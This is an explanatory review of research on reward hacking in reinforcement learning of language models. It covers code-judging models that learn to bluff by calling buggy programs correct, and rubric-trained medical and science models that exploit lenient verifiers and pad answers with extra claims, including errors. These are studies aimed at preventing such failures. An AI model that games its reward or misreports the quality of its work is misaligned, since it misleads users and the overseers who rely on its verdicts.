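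Bottman and Oblomkov say that a model bluffs when it answers "correct" for a buggy program, and makes an attempt when it answers "buggy" and gives a counterexample. They measure honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model calls buggy when it always chooses its most probable output. Because these definitions concern only behaviour, a model that searched for a bug and missed it counts as bluffing, just like one that never looked. A model that calls every program buggy is perfectly honest by this measure, so the figure means little without the share of correct programs that the model recognises.

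Take one buggy program and a group of n answers, k of which are bluffs. A bluff always earns b and an attempt earns pr on average. Under GRPO, the expected advantages are then:

bluff: (n − k)/n · (b − pr)

attempt: k/n · (pr − b)

Whatever the mix of answers, training favours attempts if pr is greater than b and bluffs if it is smaller. Honesty should therefore survive when

pr/b > 1

An attempt earns r with probability p and otherwise nothing, while a bluff always earns b. If p is 0.66, r has to be more than about 1.5 times b (1/0.66) for attempts to earn more on average. Suppose b and r are both 0.6. An attempt then earns 0.40 on average, and in a group of three bluffs and five attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of 0.13 and each attempt −0.08. If r is 0.97 instead, an attempt averages 0.64, just above the bluff's 0.6. The arithmetic is the same for abstention rewards, except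 that the guaranteed reward goes to "I don't know" instead of the bluff.

### The pull from correct programs

This rule leaves out the correct programs in the training set. On those, "correct" is the right answer and always earns b, while "buggy" earns nothing because no counterexample exists. Training pushes the model towards "correct" on these programs, and because the same parameters produce both verdicts, the push carries over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov derive that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest only when

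p̃r/b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate with more weight on programs where the model still wavers between the two verdicts, and κ is the pull from the correct programs:

κ = s · (Wₒ/Wₜ) · (c/b)

If the model calls a program buggy with probability h, that program contributes h(1 − h) to W, which is 0.25 when h is 0.5 and 0 when h is 0 or 1. Wₒ is the total over correct programs and Wₜ is the total over buggy ones. On a correct program, the right verdict earns c more reward than the wrong one, and in the code task c equals b. The quantity s is how much an update on correct programs changes the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs.

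For a Qwen coding model with 3 billion parameters, s was 0.89 and Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, honesty should rise from the first step only if pr/b is above about 2.1. If pr/b is between 1 and 2.1, honesty should fall at first. As the model learns to recognise correct programs, Wₒ shrinks, which lowers κ, and honesty should recover if the model is still making attempts.

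In a run at a ratio of 1.25, the coder's honesty fell from 66% to zero by step 30, then rose to 39% by step 100. A second run at the same ratio used only buggy programs, which removes the pull toward dishonesty. Honesty reached 92% by step 10 and 100% by step 20, but by step 30 the model no longer called any correct program correct.

### Tests on logic, code and mathematics

Most of the experiments used logic problems in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each problem gives facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and the model must decide whether a goal can be derived from them. It can prove "derivable" with a chain of steps and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow. Although both answers can be proved, Bottman and Oblomkov gave a reward of b for "derivable" without a valid proof, so that it would stand in for the uncheckable "correct". They used proofs two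 and three levels deep, and tested a model at each depth with and without earlier training that raised p. Two code models and a set of school mathematics problems added three conditions to these four, for a total of seven.

They counted a run as surviving if honesty ended at 60% or more and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or less. No run with pr/b above 1 collapsed. On the shallower logic problems, where p was 0.77, every run with a ratio of 0.80 or below ended with no honest answers, and every run at 0.95 or above survived. On the deeper problems, where p was 0.66, a run at 0.80 collapsed and both runs at 1.07 survived. In mathematics, where "I don't know" earned the certain payoff, the model gave that answer on at least 99% of problems at a ratio of 0.78 but attempted 94% of them at 0.94.

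Avoiding collapse is a low bar, as the code models show. The second one is Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters.

| pr/b | Coder: buggy programs recognised | Coder: correct programs recognised | Phi: buggy programs recognised | Phi: correct programs recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
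| 2.0 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3.0 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

With r at 1.25, both models were still recovering when training ended, and both reported fewer bugs than they had before training. The collapses are clearly degradation, because the models reported most bugs at the start, and runs that differed only in the size of r kept or raised that rate.

### The checker and the lottery

Some runs survived slightly below the threshold because the model's success rate rose during training. To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery on the logic problems. On an underivable problem, the lottery gave the answer "underivable" a reward of r with probability p, whether or not the model's list was valid. The checker and the lottery gave the same expected reward at the start, but only the checker's increased as the model improved.

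At a ratio of 0.95 on the shallower problems, b was 0.6 and r was 0.737, so an attempt had to succeed 81% of the time to match the bluff. The model's success rate started at 77%. Under the checker, honesty fell in all four runs to a low of between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160, by which time the success rate had reached 86% or 87%. In all four lottery runs, honesty ended at 1% or less.

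A model could also raise its success rate by attempting only easy problems. Bottman and Oblomkov therefore compared the trained models with the original one on the same problems. They attribute about 11 points of a 12-point gain to better answers and 1 point to easier problems.

Bottman and Oblomkov describe the process as a race, because the checker can improve attempts only while the model still makes some. In nine pairs of runs below the threshold, five of the checked runs survived, two ended in between and two collapsed, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. For the deeper problems at a ratio of 0.92, the researchers recorded a prediction beforehand that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving. None of the three survived, but they ended 20% to 47% honest, while the lottery runs ended almost 0% honest.

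### Paying too much, and cutting later

A larger reward for finding bugs helps only up to a point. If the push towards "buggy" is strong enough, it outweighs what the model learns from correct programs. Using measurements from before training, Bottman and Oblomkov estimated that this happens above a ratio of about 2.2 for both code models. At 3, the models called about half of correct programs buggy. Half of the test programs were correct, so each model's overall accuracy is the average of its two columns. The coder's was 73% before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2 and 69% at 3. Phi's was about 70% both before training and at 3. The highest reward made the models report more bugs without making them better at telling buggy programs from correct ones.

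*PreciseCoder* (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026) reports a related side effect in models trained to repair code with a reward based only on passing tests. Every program they trained on had a bug. When asked to fix programs that were already correct, a 4-billion-parameter model left 31% of them untouched before this training and 19% after it. The decline was smaller in models with 9 and 27 billion parameters. All three models broke slightly fewer correct programs after training, so most of the extra edits were unnecessary but did no damage that the tests could detect. When the reward also favoured edits confined to the faulty lines, the smallest model left 48% of the correct programs untouched.

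The minimum r needed to keep a model honest also falls as the model improves, so a model first trained with a higher r can later stay honest with a lower one. Bottman and Oblomkov recommend cutting r once the model's current success rate is high enough to keep pr/b above 1 after the cut. On the deeper logic problems, a first phase that rewarded only valid proofs and lists raised p from 0.66 to 0.77. They then set r at 1.39 times b, which made pr/b 0.92 for the original model and 1.07 for the improved one. Three runs from the improved model stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended at 78% to 82%. Runs from the original model with the same r and b ended at 20% to 47%.

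On the shallower problems, one model trained for 100 steps at a ratio of 3 and then at 0.95, and it stayed at least 89% honest after the ratio was cut. When the first phase used the lottery, the success rate did not rise, and honesty dropped to 29% after the cut before recovering to 83%. Nobody has shown that this schedule works on code, where a ratio of 3 would already be above the ceiling.

### What the truth probe can show

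A collapsed model might have lost the ability to tell derivable goals from underivable ones, or it might still distinguish them internally but no longer show this in its answers. To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted the probe before reinforcement learning, when it was 99% accurate on the shallower problems, and applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still scored a derivable problem above an underivable one 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the underivable problems also scored higher than before, so the probe classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable at its original cutoff.

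Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that a collapsed model "stops reporting the truth but still represents it". The probe shows that training had not erased information about the truth, but not that the model uses this information when it answers, let alone that it intends to deceive. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the signal of a truth probe on a 9-billion-parameter model into separate features. Removing 16 features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that mattered mainly to the probe.

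A shifted cutoff might explain the collapse without any hidden knowledge. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. Its output scores still favoured "yes" more strongly for valid conclusions, and subtracting one constant from those scores raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. If the collapsed logic models work the same way, the reward mainly made them too ready to say "derivable", and a similar correction might restore some of their honesty.

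### How far the result carries

Bottman and Oblomkov's models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and were trained for at most 200 steps per phase. The logic problems were synthetic, each bug was a single planted change, and each code result comes from one run. Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this would move the threshold, but did not train a model that way.

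The more important limit is that the reward for unchecked answers was deliberate. Hidden tests could have exposed every bug in the code task, but the reward did not depend on them. On the logic problems, honesty stayed at 90% or more when only valid proofs and lists were rewarded.

A developer would normally run the available tests before rewarding the answer "correct". In Xu and colleagues' measurements, public tests caught 82% to 91% of wrong programs. Suppose tests miss 15% of buggy programs and the model can't identify which ones. A bluff then earns 0.15b on average, and with p at 0.66, an attempt earns more when r is above about 0.23b. This estimate is rough, because counterexamples are probably harder to find for bugs that escape the tests, and correct programs would still push the model toward answering "correct". Even so, the pressure to bluff would be much weaker than in the experiments.

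Imperfect tests also did little harm in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), which studied models that write code instead of judging it. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with either the original tests, about three per task, or about a hundred extra ones. The original tests rewarded 2,821 answers that failed the extra tests, and nearly half of these had real bugs. Yet the model trained on the original tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower on new tasks, with an upper bound of 0.75, and the share of wrong programs earning a reward did not grow. This is probably because correct code generally passes weak tests too, so buggy code had no advantage. In Bottman and Oblomkov's collapsed runs, by contrast, bluffing earned more reward than an honest attempt.

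A model's verdicts can still be wrong when the reward checks both acceptances and rejections. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge programs and compared its verdicts with official test results. Of these programs, 85% were faulty. When they rewarded only the verdict, the model almost stopped running its own tests, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed below 60%. They then cut the reward for correctly rejecting a program to 0.05 and added 0.75 for a working counterexample. The share of faulty programs for which the model found one rose from 41% to 63%. Correctly accepting a program still earned the full reward of 1, even without evidence that the model had tested it.

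## Training on medical and science rubrics

Most medical questions have no answer that a program can confirm, so developers use rubrics to train models on them. Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 20,000 medical questions and tested it on HealthBench. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, which cover 5,000 conversations. In the best version of rubric training, a judge model read the rubric and then gave each answer a single rating. This raised the HealthBench score by up to 31% compared with the simplest alternative, in which the judge rates each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric. Training on science questions gave a gain of up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions with an answer key, so the method also helped on a test that doesn't use rubrics.

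Physicians also did not have to write the rubrics. In a smaller experiment on HealthBench questions, rubrics that a model had written from reference answers worked about as well as the physicians' own. Training with the model's rubrics produced a score of 35.9%, compared with 34.8% for the physicians' rubrics and 23.9% for plain ratings. In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of machine-written rubrics, covering about 110,000 questions and averaging more than 30 criteria for each medical one. A 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on it scored 69.3 on HealthBench, while OpenAI's far larger GPT-5 scored 67.2. The method has since spread to many other tasks without an answer key, which the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) catalogues.

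But HealthBench is also scored with rubrics. If rubrics tend to leave out the same qualities, a model can lose those qualities in training and still do well on the test. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to compare HealthBench scores with ratings from judges who don't use the rubrics.

### A training verifier and a panel

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison. The team included Gunjal, one of the inventors of the method being tested. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that already follows instructions, on 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub. The reward was the weighted share of criteria that the verifier marked as met.

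In each subject they ran GRPO twice, changing only the verifier. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model popular for its low price. The strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model. A panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the answers against the same rubrics, but its marks did not count toward the reward. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of both.

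The panel is a better marker than GPT-4o-mini, but it still makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the models with medical and science experts on about 3,200 marks in each subject. On a measure where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel's members scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76.

This design separates two ways a rubric reward can go wrong. If the training verifier and the panel disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, the verifier is likely at fault. If the panel agrees that the answer meets the rubric but judges it worse without the rubric, the fault is in the rubric.

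### Credit for criteria the answer didn't meet

Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training verifier had just begun to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel models rejected. With the weak verifier, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The share also rose by about 25 points when two larger Qwen models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, were trained on medicine with the weak verifier.

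The share can rise even while answers improve, because once a model has made the easy improvements, a larger part of any new credit will be error. The panel's own scores are a better guide to whether the answers got worse. In the weak medical run, the panel's average score for the model's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's score was still climbing. The HealthBench score also rose, from 21.4 to 29.3, then fell to 27.7. Under the strong verifier, it reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. So the model trained with the weak verifier was still better than the base model by the rubric's standards, but much of the reward it earned in the second half of training did not reflect better answers.

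Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 of these wrongly credited criteria and had a model sort them by cause. Three errors caused nearly all of them, in roughly equal numbers. One criterion from their medical rubrics illustrates all three. To meet it, an answer must state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. The answers below are invented.

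- *Part of a compound criterion.* The answer says that plasma increases more than red cells, but not that this dilutes the blood. The verifier gives full credit for half the requirement.
- *Implied content treated as stated.* The answer says that haemoglobin concentration normally falls in pregnancy although the body makes more red cells. A doctor could work out the rest, and the verifier does so on the answer's behalf.
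- *Imprecise matching.* The answer says that pregnancy changes the blood and can cause anaemia. The verifier accepts the right topic in place of the right claim.

Some of these errors are more serious than others. An expert might lose nothing from the second answer, but the third would leave any reader uninformed. The strong verifier made the same kinds of errors in nearly the same proportions, but about a seventh as many.

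Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced this kind of failure in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by planting a known bias in a judge. In six of eight settings, the model learned to exploit the bias while its score without the bias stalled or fell.

A panel of frontier models is expensive to run throughout training, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to tell when to stop a run. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The weak verifier's score did not indicate when that peak occurred.

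The same measurements show that the training was teaching the model to guess what a rubric would list. With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model already scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the highest score the weak run reached without it. The model could therefore write most of what the rubrics required, but it couldn't know which thirty things a particular rubric would list without seeing it. If an extra fact can earn credit and rarely loses any, the best guess is to include more.

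### A rubric applied well

Mahmoud and colleagues tested the rubric itself by comparing answers from the final model of the strong medical run with the base model's answers on 500 questions. A panel judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% when they didn't. Excluding ties, their preference changed from the trained model to the base model on 304 of 432 questions when the rubric was removed.

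The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the exercise with the same two models on questions from HealthBench.

| Quality | Base model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
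| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

By these ratings, training made answers less factually correct, relevant and concise. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. A stronger verifier reduced the decline but did not prevent it. The overall rating fell more than twice as far with the weak verifier as with the strong one in medicine, and about five times as far in science. The science run with the strong verifier declined least, but it still beat its base model on only 37.6% of questions when the judge had no rubric.

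### What the rubrics paid for

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the cause is what the criteria reward. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 medical rubrics. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight. Most of these required facts, and the rest required disclaimers or features of style. Absence-based criteria, such as a ban on false claims, carried 8.6%. Criteria that fit neither class carried 1.1%.

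The imbalance is understandable, because someone writing a rubric can list the facts a good answer should contain, especially with a reference answer to hand, but can't list every way an answer could be misleading, padded or subtly wrong.

An invented example shows how this can favour a worse answer. A patient who takes warfarin to reduce clotting asks whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. A short answer tells the patient not to take it without asking a doctor or pharmacist, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, and says that paracetamol is usually safer. A longer answer gives the same advice, explains that ibuprofen irritates the stomach and makes platelets less effective, and lists black stools, nosebleeds and unexplained bruises as warning signs. But it also says that the two drugs are safe together if taken four hours apart, which is false and could harm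 the patient.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Explains how ibuprofen contributes to bleeding | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Lists at least three warning signs of bleeding | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Contains no medically incorrect statement | 2 | 2 | 0 |
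| Total | 20 | 14 | 18 |

The long answer scores 0.90 and the short one 0.70, even though the verifier makes no mistake here. If these two answers formed a GRPO group, the long answer would have a positive advantage and the short one a negative advantage. Training would then make every part of the long answer more likely, including the sentence about the four hours.

The short answer would win only if the last criterion were worth more than 6 points, which is over a quarter of the total weight. Even then, the criterion is either met or not met, so a second false statement would not lower the score further, while each additional fact could still raise it.

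The criteria that the trained model learned to meet fit this account. By the panel's judgments, the share of presence-based weight that its answers earned rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based weight fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share for disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. It fits the account less well that, within the absence-based group, the share for criteria that require a judge to check that statements are true rose slightly, from 36.2% to 39.1%. The group's whole decline came from criteria that forbid particular content, such as made-up eligibility rules.

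### How far the evidence supports the cause

Mahmoud and colleagues extracted individual claims from the answers and found that the number of false claims rose with presence scores, but the proportion of claims that were false did not change. The fall in factual correctness therefore reflects longer answers that contain more errors at the same error rate. This is worse for a patient who acts on everything in an answer, but someone who looks up a single fact is no more likely to be misled.

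The ratings could not reflect this difference, because the instructions tied the factual scale to the number of errors. An answer with no detectable errors earned 7, one with three or four earned 3, and one with five or more earned 1. Judges were also told that a long list with several mistakes should score below a shorter, fully accurate answer. Two of the other qualities, conciseness and relevance, directly penalise padding. So the judges "without a rubric" still had general criteria, which favoured the base model's style. Many doctors would probably endorse those criteria, but different instructions might have produced a smaller gap than 78.4%.

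Nobody checked the judges' preference for the base model against people's preferences. The comparison with experts covered only marks on single criteria, not choices between two whole answers. The three judges agreed with one another, each preferring the base model on 68% to 73% of questions. They could still share a bias, though judge models' familiar bias towards longer answers would have helped the trained model.

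The conflict was much weaker on the HealthBench questions. Excluding ties, judges with the physicians' rubrics preferred the trained model on 68% of questions, and judges without them preferred the base model on 57%. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effect to HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight is absence-based. That could explain why judges who used those rubrics favoured the trained model less, but not why judges who never saw them rated it less harshly, because the model had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases. A more likely reason for the milder ratings is that the model's answers to HealthBench questions grew less, to 3,444 characters instead of 5,778.

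The link between the imbalance and the decline is also only a correlation, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. When they followed the same questions through training, presence scores rose with answer length (a correlation of 0.53) and absence scores did not. But length and presence scores both climbed during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Each combination of model, subject and verifier had only one training run. The changes went in the same direction in all four main runs, but their exact size could depend on chance.

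Other experiments support parts of the explanation. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes a test in which two models were told to answer 406 clinical cases concisely or in detail. The detailed answers were about three to four times as long, and both models' rubric scores rose with length. The researchers changed the length themselves, so the result is more than a correlation, but asking for detail also changes an answer's content. OpenAI's HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark, corrects for length. By the formula in the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), an answer loses 2.94 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000, so an answer of 5,778 characters would lose about 11 points.

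Some extra length is useful, however, because a missing dose or warning sign can matter more to a patient than an unnecessary paragraph. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a diagnostic system tested on that benchmark, reports that answers under 2,000 characters scored 0.47 on average and those between 2,000 and 3,000 scored 0.68. The shortest answers scored lower because they left out things the rubric required.

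Not every experiment found that longer answers score higher. *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) found almost no correlation between length and HealthBench scores, but average length ranged only from 1,157 to 1,700 characters across training methods. That range is too narrow to show what happens when answers nearly triple in length.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing whether a rubric's content determines which abilities decline. They trained one copy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model only on instruction-following rubrics and another only on rubrics for creativity and empathy. The first copy lost 2.2 points on a test of emotional intelligence, and the second lost about 6 points on each of two instruction-following tests. Each copy got worse at something its rubrics left out, but the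 copies also practised on different tasks, which may account for some of the difference.

The direct test would be to train the same model on the same questions and change only the balance between presence-based and absence-based criteria. Gunjal and colleagues did something similar when they removed the "pitfall" criteria, their version of absence-based criteria, from a set of machine-written rubrics. The HealthBench score was 37.2% with or without them. HealthBench mostly rewards presence and would register little of a decline in relevance or conciseness, so the unchanged score is weak evidence that absence-based criteria hardly matter.

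Many of the pitfalls may also have rewarded answers for including something. The instructions for writing medical rubrics required each pitfall to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". In a published example about treating a patient whose blood is too acidic, the only pitfall deducts a point if the answer fails to mention the danger of correcting the acidity too fast, so a model can avoid the penalty by adding a sentence about that danger.

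## Changing the rubric to recover what it misses

The rubrics in the last section mostly rewarded answers for including things, and models trained on them wrote long answers that judges without the rubric liked less. Fixing this with better criteria requires someone to notice what the rubric is missing. Several research groups have tried repairs that depend less on someone noticing. Some only make the existing criteria harder to exploit, while others can reward a quality that the original rubric left out.

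### Criteria that have to hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to the way rubric rewards add up criteria. In a weighted sum, an answer that misses the most important criterion can recover the lost points by meeting easier ones.

Suppose a parent writes that their eight-week-old baby has a fever, and the rubric has three criteria of equal weight. The answer should tell the parent to take the baby to hospital now, say that a fever at this age can mean a serious infection, and explain how to keep the baby comfortable. A grouped version of the rubric combines the first two criteria, and an answer gets their two thirds of the total credit only if it meets both.

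| Invented answer | Hospital now | Infection | Comfort | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief and urgent | Yes | Yes | No | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Informative, no referral | No | Yes | Yes | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Complete | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Under the weighted sum the first two answers tie, so GRPO treats them alike, although following the second might mean a very ill baby stays at home. Grouping halves the second answer's score.

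Grouping the criteria also changes which improvement raises the expected reward most. Suppose the model warns of infection in 90% of its answers and refers the user to a hospital in 20%, independently of each other. Under the weighted sum, an increase of ten percentage points in either one raises the expected reward by 0.033. With grouping, the same increase raises it by 0.06 for the referral but only 0.013 for the warning, because the warning earns nothing without the referral, which is usually missing.

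To test this, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical questions from RubricHub, with three runs for each version of the reward. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then scored the trained models' answers to HealthBench questions. The "coverage" score uses the criteria written for each question, and the "appropriateness" score uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text.

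| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the maximum length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric (grouped and rewritten) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one new criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| ProRubric plus one new criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

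Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length alone doesn't explain the loss. An overall rating from a judge who had read the whole rubric worked as well as grouping, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit within each group. The all-or-nothing rule therefore seems to matter less than no longer rewarding each criterion separately.

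Grouping makes the existing criteria harder to exploit but doesn't add any new quality to the rubric. The full method, ProRubric, goes slightly further by having a model rewrite each group as a short description and add a condition that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. Removing these conditions lowered the appropriateness score by 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

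The new criterion in the last two rows required the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. It raised the weighted sum's score by 8 points, nearly as much as grouping did. The researchers don't count it as part of their method because it is so close to what the physicians' criteria measure. But the result shows that adding a criterion for the missing quality can help about as much as reorganising the whole rubric, and that making both changes keeps most of each gain.

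None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. They still add the groups' scores together, so extra material can still raise the total, and ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters compared with the untrained model's 3,000. Ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's example answers, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, did much better, reaching 66.3 on appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric. However, the model's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell by nearly 6 points.

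All of these scores come from models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another (0.62 compared with 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but it did clearly worse on complex responses. It had also written ProRubric's group descriptions. When two models compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's to the untrained model's in about 67% of the pairs it could decide, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%. So grouping fairly clearly beats the weighted sum in medicine, but whether it makes training worthwhile is unclear.

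### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but ignores a random selection of the criteria at each training step. Every answer in a GRPO group is scored on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable.

Over many steps, dropout leaves the relative importance of each criterion unchanged, but it adds noise, especially to answers whose lead comes from a single criterion. Suppose one answer is 4 points above its group's average because of one criterion, and another is 4 points above because of four criteria worth a point each. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both answers keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. Training therefore reinforces a trick that satisfies one criterion less steadily than it reinforces a broad improvement.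 Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have established it.

They trained Qwen models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another developer, graded answers to separate test questions. These are its scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Peak | Average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% |
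| Medicine, half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. Even with dropout, the science model lost 16 points between its peak and step 600. A developer could get much of the benefit by stopping at the peak, but finding the peak requires a judge that costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini.

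The medical gains may also be chance. For the 4-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues trained the half-dropped version twice. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the single run without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, though it rests on only one run of each kind.

Rubrics often include several criteria for the same requirement, which weakens dropout. If three criteria cover one requirement and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria together. This scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six of their main comparisons. But the largest gain was for the medical model they had trained twice, and in the earlier pair of runs, ordinary dropout scored about a point higher.

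Dropout can't reward a quality missing from the rubric, because no random selection of the rubric's criteria will include it. It could still protect such a quality indirectly by keeping the model from filling its answers with headings and placeholder lists. Without dropout, every science answer late in training ran to the maximum length.

### Rubrics that change during training

Dropout varies the reward without regard to the model's errors, whereas *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses those errors to decide what to change. Fan and Yoon first tested how much a judge's credit depends on an answer's content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 70%.

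Their method therefore has the judge mark three things for each criterion: whether the answer fulfils the requirement, whether the relevant content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three marks is the one that counts. After each stage of training, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the model fails most often, within limits that stop an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. A model also rewrites ambiguous criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" might become "asks for the patient's location", so that a general remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. The method keeps a revision only if it brings the judge's marks closer to those of a panel of reference judges and preserves the original requirement.

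This last condition means that the revisions cannot add a new quality, but another part of the reward can. It multiplies the rubric score by a factor for relevance, coherence and concision, which halves the score if any of the three is entirely absent. Relevance and concision are the qualities that declined in the earlier medical experiments. When Fan and Yoon removed parts of the method to compare versions, they always kept this factor, so they can't show how much it contributed.

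On PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions answered with yes, no or maybe, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 6 to 20 percentage points across three models. Its lead over the best of the three other training algorithms that Fan and Yoon tested was much smaller, at 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. PubMedQA has an answer key, so these results don't depend on a judge's taste, but they also provide little evidence about unchecked qualities. On the open-ended questions of HealthBench-Hard, where GPT-5.5 judged the answers, MetaRubric beat ordinary GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points.

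The final rubric was not much use by itself. When Fan and Yoon retrained the 4-billion-parameter model from the start with it, the model scored 9.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.6 for ordinary GRPO with the original rubric and 13.0 for the full method. Each was run only once, so the difference could be luck, but it fits the idea that the revisions correct what a particular model is getting wrong at the time rather than describe a good answer better.

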